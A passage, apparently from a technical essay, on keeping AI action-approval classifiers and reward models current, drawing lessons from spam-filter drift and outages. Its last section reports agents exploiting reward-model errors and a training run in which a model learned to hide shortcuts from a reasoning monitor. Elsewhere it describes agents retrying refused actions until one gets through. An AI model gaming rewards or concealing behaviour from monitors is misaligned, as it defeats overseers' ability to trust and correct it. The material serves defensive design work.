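| One week | Weekly | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| One month | Weekly, only the most uncertain half of the data | 1% | 98.0% | not tested | 97.8% |

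The last three columns give the share of jailbreaks caught. Each variation ran only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. But when the detector started with one week of labels, its own verdicts were clearly a poor substitute for true labels. Training only on uncertain prompts also removed the benefit of self-labelling, probably because the detector is most likely to mislabel those prompts.

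Completely new attacks are a greater danger. Two automated attack methods that were absent from the data produced prompts that got harmful answers from a language model, and the detector caught only 10% and 14% of these prompts. If they had arrived during the year, the detector would have labelled most of them harmless and then trained on those wrong labels. A second tool, which replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten others and checks whether the language model answers those too, caught 51% and 79%. Because it tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording, it can supply correct labels for examples that the detector would have got wrong.

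Approval models are less suited to self-labelling than this detector, which missed almost nothing at first. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in its first test, so if it labelled its own training data, it would mark about that share of them "good". Piet and colleagues also assumed that the correct label for a given prompt never changes. After a policy change, an approval model's verdicts still follow the old rule, so retraining on them would only reinforce that rule.

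### New examples or new features

Some errors persist however many new examples an operator adds. *A Case-Based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (2005), an earlier paper by Delany and colleagues, therefore describes a filter that is updated at two levels. The filter stores labelled emails and compares each new message with the most similar ones. The first level of update adds new emails to the store, and the second periodically reselects the words and other features used to judge similarity. The paper found both levels effective in tracking drift.

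In the 2006 follow-up, the filter added every misclassified email to its stored examples daily and reselected its features monthly. Without the monthly step, the filter would not use the name of a newly advertised drug when comparing emails, even if it had stored a hundred that contained the name. The researchers tested the filter on two collections of 10,000 emails, each covering about a year. It did at least as well as groups of up to ten classifiers trained on mail from different periods. But the researchers knew the correct label for every message, which the operator of a live filter would not.

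Changing the information in an approval model's input is the equivalent of reselecting features. Anthropic did this when it added whether a repository is public. If an error persists after retraining, the team should look for two actions that have identical inputs but opposite correct verdicts. If it finds such a pair, it should add the missing information before paying for more labels.

### How much old data to keep

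A model trained on a short window of recent data adapts quickly, but the window may contain too few examples of rare harms. Suppose reviewers label 2,000 actions a day, and three actions a month are attempts to upload secrets. A three-month window contains about 180,000 labels but only nine such attempts, compared with 72 in a two-year window.

The team can use different time windows for good and bad actions. It can take routine good actions from the last few months and keep confirmed bad ones for years, as long as they are still bad under the current policy. This makes bad actions more common in the training data than in real traffic, so the team has to correct the scores for the true base rate.

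Keeping examples of old attacks also protects against their return, since spammers seem to have rotated through the same techniques. Delany and colleagues tested groups of classifiers in which each new classifier replaced either the oldest one or those that did worst on recent mail. Removing the worst performers gave the best results of the group methods. But a classifier that specialises in an old trick does badly while nobody uses that trick, so this method may discard the classifier shortly before the trick comes back.

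Updating an existing neural network only on new data can also make it forget. Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, study this problem in classifiers for hate speech and similar content. A common remedy, called replay, stores a small set of old examples and mixes them into every update. Training then minimises:

average loss on new examples + λ × average loss on stored examples

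A larger λ gives the old examples more weight. If the store has a fixed size, each kind of content gets a smaller share as new kinds arrive. A store of 1,000 examples can hold 100 of each kind if there are ten kinds, but only 20 of each if there are fifty. Senarath and Purohit supplement the stored examples with variants that use related words from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that volunteers keep up to date with slang. This worked better than ordinary replay in their tests.

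Models updated in steps often do worse than a model trained on all the data at once. Large platforms may find full retraining too expensive or be unable to keep old posts for privacy reasons. A team that collects 2,000 labels a day has only 730,000 after a year, so it can probably retrain from scratch on every label that is still valid.

### How few new labels can be enough

Liu and colleagues found that a few hundred labels can be enough to adapt a general language model to a moderation policy. They compared two training methods on three of Meta's moderation tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the labelled answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each example, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (200 in one task and 661 in another) often matched or beat supervised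 fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

Choosing the examples well further reduced the number needed. The researchers had a model answer each of 677 examples six times and selected the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. An operator can find such examples before anyone labels them, because the selection uses only the model's own answers.

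However, this selection leaves out confident mistakes. In the same set, all six of the model's answers were wrong on 76 examples, more than the number on which its answers differed. Leaving out these mistakes did no harm in this experiment, perhaps because they provided little useful training signal. But Liu and colleagues did not test the method on later data, where a confident mistake may be the first sign of a new attack, so random audits are still necessary.

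Training with fewer labels also takes more computing and more carefully designed rewards. In one task, the share of violations caught at 90% precision rose from 17% to 65% when the number of answers per example increased from eight to 64. When the reward depended only on the final verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The researchers added rewards for the length and quality of the reasoning, and in some cases another language model was the judge. An outdated judge could pass its errors on to the new classifier.

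### Events that should trigger an update

Many changes that affect an approval model have a known date, so a team can prepare for them instead of waiting for the next scheduled retraining or an alarm.

| Event | First step | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| New agent version | Run it on past tasks and review its riskiest actions | If it makes mistakes that the approval model misses |
| New tool | Check which of its actions reach the approval model | If the model misjudges examples of harmful use |
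| New policy | Edit the written rules and relabel affected cases | If the model learned from verdicts under the old policy |
| New storage service or server | Update the list of trusted places | Usually unnecessary |
| New base model for the approval model | Rerun the labelled test cases | If important verdicts have got worse |
| Serious miss | Add a temporary rule and search the logs for similar actions | If a rule can't separate good cases from bad ones |

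Before releasing a new agent version, the team might review 300 of its actions. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours, or five hours per person with five reviewers. A random sample of that size would probably contain no overeager actions, so the reviewers should select the riskiest ones. They should also include actions that the previous version never attempted, because the approval model may have no comparable examples.

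Editing a written policy costs less than retraining, so a team can do it more often. If the edit and its testing cost $500 and k is still $40, the cost rule gives an interval of five days. But the edit has to fix whatever is causing the losses, so the team needs recent misses to work from.

The schedule is still necessary for changes that nobody announces, such as a gradual shift in how people use the agent. A retraining prompted by an event should restart the 20-day count only if it also includes recent labels from the rest of the traffic. If the team only adds 300 examples of a new tool, the training data for every other kind of action is as old as before.

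## Releasing updates and handling a stale or failed model

On 1 January 2010, mail servers running SpamAssassin began adding spam points to ordinary messages because of their date. SpamAssassin's developers had known about the fault for more than a year and had corrected it in their development version, but the correction had not reached the servers. Retraining a model or editing a policy can fail in the same way if the new version doesn't run everywhere.

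### SpamAssassin on New Year's Day 2010

SpamAssassin adds up points from many tests and by default treats a message as spam at 5 points. One test looked for dates "grossly in the future", which some spammers use to keep their mail at the top of the inbox. It matched any year from 2010 to 2099 instead of comparing the date with the current one.

jmason.ie's *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), an account by the developer who made the correction, puts the test's score at 3.5 points. From New Year's Day, an ordinary message therefore needed only 1.5 points from other tests to count as spam. In the first 13 hours, the false alarm rate was 2%. It wasn't higher probably because most legitimate mail scores well below 1.5.

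Tests on archived mail could not have revealed the fault. Before 2010, a date in 2010 or later was a sign of spam, so SpamAssassin's automatic scoring procedure gave a high score to the rule that checked for such dates. Even a time-ordered split would have missed the problem, because no correctly dated mail from 2010 existed yet.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2008 | First report that the test will match ordinary mail from 2010 |
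| Mid-2009 | A developer corrects the development version but forgets the stable version |
| 1 January 2010 | The test starts to match ordinary mail |
| 1 January 2010, about 19:00 UTC | SpamAssassin's update service offers the corrected test |
| 21 July 2011 | Red Hat releases a corrected package for Enterprise Linux 5 |

*SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010) dates the correction to 30 June 2009, while a comment in Apache SpamAssassin's *revamp DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX rules* (2010) implies a date about a month later. Either way, the correction was ready at least five months before the bug took effect.

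In *NOTICE*, O'Shea (2010) told users to run SpamAssassin's updater, which downloads new rules without replacing the whole program. But many servers didn't run it. In *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later*, Lysis reported that the nightly update job was off by default on Ubuntu. In the same discussion, a tester installed the corrected file and found that it had no effect until he restarted the program that used it. In April, another administrator discovered that his rented server wasn't set up to receive Ubuntu's updated packages.

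Red Hat's system also left the nightly job off. The bug report *SpamAssassin new year 2010 issue with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX 0.0* (ritz, 2010) shows that the company first closed the case because users could turn the job on themselves. The company released a corrected package more than 18 months after the fault appeared.

An update is finished only when every running copy of the model uses it. An operator can check this by recording the model version with each decision. If 3% of yesterday's decisions came from the old version, someone has to find the machines that made them.

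Custom rules can also prevent users from receiving updates. Auto mode's users can add their own rules to Anthropic's built-in lists. According to Anthropic, users who include a marker for the default rules also receive later changes to those rules. Without the marker, their list replaces the built-in one, and they don't receive protections that Anthropic adds later. Users can run a command that prints the rules in effect, which is safer than assuming that an update has changed them.

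### Gmail's outage in January 2026

For 4 hours and 53 minutes on 24 January 2026, many Gmail messages arrived without a complete spam check. Gmail delivered them with a banner warning that it had not scanned them. This was an outage rather than drift. The filter often failed to return a verdict, but its verdicts had not become less accurate, so retraining would not have helped.

Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) traces the outage to a temporary error in a component that analyses incoming mail. Other systems retried their failed requests, which overloaded the spam checks for hours after the original error. Google gives no figures for the extra traffic, but if programs at three levels each make up to three attempts, one message can cause 27 requests at the lowest level.

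Google's engineers added capacity, switched off some functions and limited retries. The company then planned five lasting changes:

- better emergency controls, so that engineers can adjust traffic by hand
- dropping the least important work first during an overload
- fewer retries in the mail delivery system
- passing deadlines to every service, so that none keeps working on a request after it has expired
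- more memory and computing power for the anti-abuse systems

Automated monitoring alerted the engineers ten minutes after the outage began, because failed checks produce errors that software can count. SpamAssassin's faulty test produced no errors because it ran exactly as written, so only someone looking at its verdicts could notice the problem. An approval model needs both automated error monitoring and people who review its verdicts.

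### Checks before a release

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases with known correct verdicts, which a team runs through every new version of its approval model. It should contain past serious misses, good actions that an earlier version blocked, and examples for each rule in the policy. The team has to relabel the affected cases whenever the policy changes.

The set should also cover conditions that haven't occurred yet. Before Ubuntu released its correction, a tester tried mail dated 2009, 2010 and 2020. For an approval model, the team could add actions that involve next year's dates, a server due for retirement, or an access token that has expired.

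A better total score can hide new mistakes. Anthropic tested an improved version of auto mode's classifier on attacks not used in developing it. It reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. That is an improvement on average, but a team would still want to know whether the newly missed attacks included password leaks.

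#### Silent running and changed decisions

In silent running, the new model evaluates live actions alongside the old one, but only the old model's decisions take effect. SpamAssassin's developers similarly tested replacements for the faulty date test by giving each new rule a score of 0.01, too low to matter, and counting the messages it matched. In one day's results, a rule for dates far in the future matched 0.2445% of spam and 0.0004% of good mail. Several rules for nearer dates matched so few messages that a developer proposed merging them.

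Running the new model silently also narrows down what reviewers need to check, because the two models disagree on only a few actions. Suppose an approval model makes 350,000 decisions a week, and 350 of the actions are overeager. The old model misses 60 of them and raises 1,400 false alarms. Like the update to auto mode's classifier, the new model catches half of the overeager actions the old one missed and misses 2% of those it caught. It also removes 400 false alarms but adds 200 others.

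| Changed decision | Overeager actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model blocked, new model approves | 6 | 400 | 406 |
| Old model approved, new model blocks | 30 | 200 | 230 |

Reviewers can check all 636 changed decisions in about 21 hours, at two minutes each. They would find that the new model misses 24 fewer overeager actions a week, and they could read each of the six new misses. In a random sample of all decisions, only about one in 58,000 would be one of those six misses.

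This comparison can't reveal the 30 overeager actions that both models miss, so it doesn't replace random audits. Silent running also can't show how an agent would respond to a new refusal, because the agent never receives it.

#### Staged release

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. Ubuntu put its SpamAssassin correction in a test channel, asked volunteers to try it, and released it to everyone after they confirmed it worked. Ubuntu waived the usual seven-day wait because the fault was already harming users. A team could make the same exception for an urgent repair and still run the regression set, which may take only minutes.

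If an approval model makes 50,000 decisions a day, a first stage with 5% of the traffic would include 2,500 of them, enough to reveal crashes or a large rise in false alarms within hours. But only two or three of those 2,500 actions would be overeager, so a moderate rise in misses would take months to show. Developers therefore have to check for such a rise before the release begins, using the regression set and the changed decisions.

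The team should assign each whole session to a single version of the approval model. If each action went to a randomly chosen version, an agent could retry a refused action, reach the other version, and so get through an action that either version wrongly approves.

### Rollback and expiry dates

Rolling back an approval model means restoring the previous version of the model along with its instructions, policy, threshold and list of trusted places. Restoring only the model could combine it with instructions written for its successor. The team should practise a rollback before it needs one, and check afterwards that every machine has returned to the old version.

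SpamAssassin users could fix the problem even more simply, by adding one line to their settings that set the faulty test's score to zero. The rest of the filter kept running. A team can prepare for a similar fault by making each rule in its policy easy to disable separately.

Rolling back to an earlier version can fix a bad update but not a stale model. Every SpamAssassin release from 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 contained the same faulty test, so going back from one to another would not have helped. After a policy change, the previous version of an approval model may enforce a rule that no longer exists.

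An expiry date makes someone review a rule or model before it becomes harmful. If SpamAssassin's date test had carried an expiry date of 31 December 2009, it would have stopped just in time. The emergency correction moved the first matching year to 2020. One developer objected that this would only delay the problem by ten years. The developers eventually removed the test. They already had a better one that compared a message's date with its arrival time.

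What should happen on a rule's expiry date depends on what the rule does. An exception that allows uploads to a contractor's server can end automatically, because the worst result is a blocked upload. A rule against deleting backups should stay in force, with a reminder sent to its owner, because ending it would allow dangerous actions. An approval model that nobody has retested by its expiry date should stop approving high-stakes actions, while routine work continues.

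In OpenAI's Codex, after Auto-review denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. According to OpenAI, the reviewer receives this approval as context and can still deny the action. Because the exception covers only that retry, it can't turn into a forgotten rule that allows similar actions a year later.

### Judges that change or disappear

An operator that uses another company's classifier may not know when that classifier changes. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a text is, and researchers have used it widely to compare language models. In 2023, for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues resubmitted about 99,000 text fragments that the service had scored by 2020. The number it rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

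Many of the new scores were clearly better. A sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang had scored 0.87 for toxicity and now scored 0.01. But even when the classifier has improved, comparing one model's old score with another's new one is misleading. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a well-known benchmark that was then only about six months old, 24 changed rank on its main toxicity measure. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

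Jigsaw had told users that it couldn't announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend a control set, a fixed group of texts that researchers rescore whenever they add a model to a benchmark. The same method works for an approval model hosted by a supplier. A team can submit the same 200 actions every day and compare the verdicts with the previous day's. The team doesn't need human labels, because a large shift must come from the supplier if the actions and the team's instructions haven't changed. Language models' outputs often vary slightly between runs, so the team first has to measure how many verdicts normally change.

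Perspective is also shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate directly. It cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

After Perspective closes at the end of the year, nobody will be able to reproduce its scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, and published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare successors with it. They urge others to save their scores too, along with the date and threshold. Users who switch to another classifier will also need a new threshold, because a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing as it did in Perspective. They can choose one by running both classifiers on the same texts, but only before Perspective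 closes.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers, which a user can keep running after the developer loses interest. They point out that OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name ending in "latest", and that the model behind this name can change. A fixed version prevents silent changes but doesn't solve drift. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining as slurs and coded language evolved. But its users had no notice of the changes and could not choose when to switch.

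### When there is no verdict

If an approval model fails to return a decision, the system around it can allow the action, block it or ask a person. For a model that makes 50,000 decisions a day, an outage as long as Gmail's would affect about 10,000 actions, of which about ten would be overeager.

For a rough comparison, assume that each overeager action does $1,000 of damage, each blocked good action wastes $0.50 of work, and reviewers earn $60 an hour. Hurried reviewers take 30 seconds per action and stop 13.6% of the overeager ones, like the testers in Anthropic's study. Careful reviewers take two minutes and stop 90%. Also assume that the riskiest tenth of the actions contains eight of the ten overeager ones.

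| Response to the outage | Damage | Lost work or reviewers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Block everything | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Ask hurried reviewers | $8,600 | $5,000 | $13,600 |
| Ask careful reviewers | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Block the riskiest tenth, allow the rest | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |

Asking a person about every action costs the most here and is impractical, since even the hurried reviews would take 83 hours of work during a five-hour outage. People are more useful for the few blocked actions that can't wait, such as an urgent repair to a live server.

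The general rule is to block an action when:

chance that it is bad × damage if it is bad > chance that it is good × loss from blocking it

In the example, the expected damage from one of the riskiest actions is $8, more than the $0.50 lost by blocking it. The expected damage from each of the other actions is about $0.22, so allowing them is cheaper. A leak could do far more than $1,000 of damage, which is a reason to block uploads of sensitive data even when they are very unlikely to be harmful.

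While the approval model is unavailable, the team needs fixed rules to identify the risky actions. It is easy to write such rules too narrowly. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" doesn't match the same command with an option between the two words. During an outage, it is safer for a rule to block somewhat too much than too little.

Gmail let messages through with a warning, which was reasonable because an email usually does no harm until the recipient clicks a link or opens an attachment, and the warning can reach them before then. If an agent deletes a database without a check, a warning afterwards is too late to prevent the loss.

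According to Anthropic, auto mode blocks an action if the server returns no verdict on it. If Anthropic has temporarily switched auto mode off, new sessions start with manual approval instead. In an automated session with nobody watching, an action that needs approval doesn't run unless the user has set up another way to approve it.

The agent should also learn whether the model refused an action or failed to judge it. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Without that information, an agent might abandon a good method for a worse one. It might also repeat the request immediately. If thousands of agents did so, they could overload the approval model, as retries overloaded Gmail's spam checks. Agents should wait longer after each failed attempt and stop after a fixed number of attempts.

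### Limits on repeated refusals

Auto mode has limits of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex similarly stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits give an agent fewer attempts to find a version of a bad action that the approval model approves.

Stopping after the first refusal would waste useful work. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

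At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance that any three consecutive good actions all trigger unrelated false alarms is about one in 16 million. A run of three blocks therefore usually has a single cause, such as an agent that persists with a bad plan or a trusted server missing from the list. False alarms alone can reach the limit of twenty, however, since a session with 5,000 good actions would have twenty of them on average.

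Handing the decision to a person can make the system less safe. If an agent kept proposing a dangerous command until auto mode asked the user, and the user reacted like the testers in Anthropic's study, they would probably approve it. The user may be more careful after three blocks, especially if prompts are otherwise rare. The prompt should still list the refused actions and why they were refused, so that the user doesn't mistake it for a routine request. For irreversible actions, stopping the agent is safer than asking someone who may approve by reflex.

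A sudden rise in the share of sessions that reach a limit may mean that the list of trusted places is out of date. But only refusals trigger the limits, so they won't catch a stale model that approves too much. The rules for an outage won't catch it either, because the model keeps returning verdicts. When an audit finds such a model, someone has to take decisions away from it. If it misjudges only deletions, the team can require human approval for those and let the model keep deciding everything else.

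Repairing the model doesn't undo what happened while it was wrong. SpamAssassin's users had to search their spam folders for lost mail after they installed the correction. A team should run the repaired model on the actions that the old model approved or never checked, starting with those the team can still reverse. If an agent uploaded a password during the outage, the team still needs to replace it.

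## When the agent is trained on the approval model's verdicts

An approval model that only blocks actions doesn't change the agent. If developers also use its scores to train the agent, it is a reward model, and its scoring mistakes can shape how the next agent behaves. Spammers had to send test messages to find a filter's mistakes, but training an agent on a reward model automatically searches for the model's mistakes, even if developers don't want it to.

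### From human choices to a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers that the agent gave to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of two answers into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(second score − first score))

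When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

The agent then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting agent:

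training reward = score − λ · log(answer's probability under the new agent / its probability under the starting agent)

A larger λ keeps the agent closer to where it started. The average of the logarithm over the agent's answers is called the KL divergence and is measured in nats. In an answer of 250 tokens (word pieces), 200 nats means the new agent gives each token it writes about 2.2 times the probability the starting agent would have given it.

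Suppose the starting agent solves a task properly 999 times in 1,000, with a score of 2, and once takes a shortcut that the reward model wrongly scores at 5. For the agent with the highest average training reward, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Penalty strength λ | Share of answers that take the shortcut |
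|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 96% |

The reward model is the same in every row. It misjudged one in a thousand of the starting agent's answers, which a test on a few hundred answers would probably have missed. With a weak penalty, training makes the shortcut behind this rare mistake the agent's normal behaviour. In terms of the earlier formula, P(x) has changed and P(y | x) has not, because people still dislike the shortcut as much as before.

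Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the agent's answers stalls or falls. Training also leads the agent to write answers unlike any in the labelled comparisons, and the reward model has had no chance to learn what people prefer among such answers.

### Reward models that lose discrimination

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured one symptom of drift by sampling two answers to each of 1,000 prompts at several points in training and calculating the difference between the reward model's scores for them. The differences varied less and less as the agent changed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, when two scores are close, the reward model can barely predict which answer people would prefer.

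Close scores are weaker evidence of decay than they may seem, because a trained agent may write more similar answers, which should get similar scores. The spread of the scores also doesn't show whether the higher-scoring answer is better.

Dou and colleagues proposed a repair that needs no new human labels. Each step first adjusts the reward model so its scores for the new agent's answers lie further apart, then trains it on the original human comparisons. They used the repaired model to train the agent for another round, and repeated this several times with a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2. The table shows how often human judges preferred the trained agent's answer to the starting agent's, on 100 prompts per task.

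| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | not reported |
| Helpful dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | not reported |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

The repair worked for a few rounds, but in the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. With 100 prompts, a four-point fall could easily be chance, and detecting one reliably would take about 1,600 comparisons per round. All three series end with a fall, but they would also do so if the researchers had stopped each series once the results got worse. The same falls appeared when the researchers used GPT-4 as a second judge.

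The repair can push the scores of two unfamiliar answers apart, but however many rounds are run, only a person can say which answer should score higher.

### Retraining the reward model four times

The obvious remedy is to collect human comparisons of the new agent's answers and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current agent answered 1,000 instructions twice, a labeller chose the better answer of each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new agent.

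A model with seven billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The agent had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, so all were small by current standards. Because the labeller was simulated, the researchers could score the agent on 2,000 new instructions throughout training, which would have taken people far too long. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

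The penalty strength λ was only 0.0001. At 200 nats, that subtracts 0.02 from the reward, enough to change a predicted preference from 50% to 50.5%. The agent was therefore almost free to exploit the reward model, and it did so in the first round. Beyond about 200 nats, the labeller's scores collapsed to below zero.

After four rounds, no method of combining the comparisons led to a similar collapse, as long as each new agent started from the original one. Wolf and colleagues compared three design choices:

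| Design choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | All so far, an equal-sized sample from every round, or only the latest | Keeping all was clearly best |
| Which reward trains the agent | The latest reward model's, or several ways of combining all of them | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where each new agent starts | The original agent, the latest agent, or a blend | The original agent was most reliable |

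Keeping all the comparisons helped most between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the reward model trained on all of them had learned from 4,000 comparisons, while the others had learned from 1,000. With the same amount of data, a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that more comparisons help, but weaker evidence that old ones have special value. The labeller's standards also never changed, so no comparison became outdated.

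Combining reward models was less useful than combining data. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their parameters, did about as well as using the latest model. But with reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores worked much better, as did using the lowest score from any model. Both did nearly as well as keeping all the comparisons.

Starting each round from the latest agent saves computing but preserves that agent's faults. Agents trained this way over-optimised again in the second round, and their average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blends of old and new agents improved steadily, though the worst individual runs never recovered. Returning to the original agent avoided inherited faults but discarded whatever the earlier agents had learned, apart from what the reward model had learned from their answers.

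Most methods improved little after the third round, and none eliminated over-optimisation. Average scores did not show all of it. Even where the reward model's average moved closer to the labeller's, the two distributions of scores diverged again once the agent had moved far from its starting point.

Because the labeller also did the final scoring, the experiment can't detect an agent that learned to exploit the labeller's mistakes. People make such mistakes too, and if they prefer a confident answer to a correct one, training the reward model on more of their comparisons will teach it the same preference.

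### When repeated retraining settles down

Each new reward model changes the agent, and the agent's new answers become the data for the next reward model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which such a loop converges. Here θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arrive once that model is in use. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the previous model's data. A model is stable if retraining on D(θ) returns θ.

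Three quantities decide whether retraining gets there:

- ε measures how strongly the data respond. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε units. The distance between two distributions is the least total movement of probability that would turn one into the other.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when the data or the parameters change.
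- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so a small change in the data moves the minimum only a little.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round reduces the distance to that model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If ε ≥ γ/β, or if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining can fail to converge.

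#### An example with one variable

Suppose an approval model predicts that a share q of an agent's clean-up commands are bad. Developers use q to train the next agent, and a higher q makes that agent more careful. The true share of bad commands is then 0.6 − 0.5q if the agent responds weakly, and 1 − 1.5q (but never below zero) if it responds strongly. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so the limit for ε is 1. The weak response has an ε of 0.5 and the strong one 1.5.

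| Retrainings | Prediction q, weak response | Prediction q, strong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 41.3% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 40.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 0% |

In both cases, a prediction of 40% would be correct and stay correct. The error halves at each retraining with the weak response. With the strong response, each correction is too large, and the model eventually alternates between rating every clean-up command bad and rating every one good, similar to how the simulated filter of Dalvi and colleagues alternated between two levels.

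A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. With the weak response, a prediction of 42.5% gives a slightly lower average loss than 40% (0.2388 instead of 0.2400). It overstates the risk, but this makes the agent more careful, which makes the agent's commands easier to predict. Retraining would never find this value, because on any fixed set of data an overestimate increases the loss.

The difference can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining leads to the worst possible model. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 − θz, where z is the data, and deploying a model with parameter θ always shifts the data to z = 0.75θ. β and γ are both 1, so retraining converges. At θ = 1, the loss is −0.25 (lower is better). Retraining sets θ to 0.75, which would lower the loss to −0.28 if the data stayed the same. But z falls to 0.56, and the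 loss rises to −0.14. Each further retraining lowers the loss on the latest data but raises it once the data shifts, and θ approaches 0, where the loss after the shift is highest. The case is artificial, but it shows that a reward model that has stopped changing isn't necessarily a good one.

#### Whether the theorem covers reward models

Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally doesn't meet the condition on ε, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different agent. In the shortcut example with λ = 0.3, raising the shortcut's lead from two points to three increases its share of the answers from 44% to 96%. With λ = 1, the share rises only from 0.7% to 2%. A stronger penalty therefore makes the data respond less to the reward model, as the theorem requires, but it also limits what the agent can learn. A neural network's loss doesn't normally have the required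 curvature either.

The theorem also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data. This is roughly true if every new agent starts from the original one, but if each agent continues from the last, its answers also depend on all the earlier reward models. Perdomo and colleagues' result is therefore not guaranteed to hold for reward models, but it may explain why returning to the original agent worked better in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

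### Google's accidental penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to this reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning.

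Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives figures for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

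If the 26% rise applies to all shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The ones the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the ones it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have recorded a large improvement while shortcuts became more common.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. But this was one small run, and larger models may respond more or less strongly.

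The result matters for approval models that read an agent's own account of its actions, as Auto-review does. If developers trained an agent on such a reviewer's verdicts, the agent could raise its reward by describing its actions more reassuringly. If the reviewer read only commands, the agent would have to change its commands to raise its reward.

### What is different from spam

Spammers targeting Hotmail needed up to a week to get around a new technique. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a complete run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single processor, and each agent trained for 6,000 steps with batches of 32 answers. Large models take far longer to train, but they also make many attempts. An audit that takes 16 days to detect a doubling of misses is fast enough for some changes in ordinary use, but a training run as short as the one in the experiment could end before the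 audit detected the change.

The agent also gets more detailed feedback than a spammer, who usually learned only whether a message had arrived. A reward model gives every answer a numerical score, so training can follow small improvements in score towards a mistake in the reward model that no single attempt would have reached. Coarser scores would hide some of this information, but they would also make it harder for the agent to learn what people want.

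On the other hand, the developers control this adversary. They can pause training, go back to an earlier agent, strengthen the penalty, or decide which verdicts the agent receives, whereas nobody could make spammers go back to the previous year's methods.

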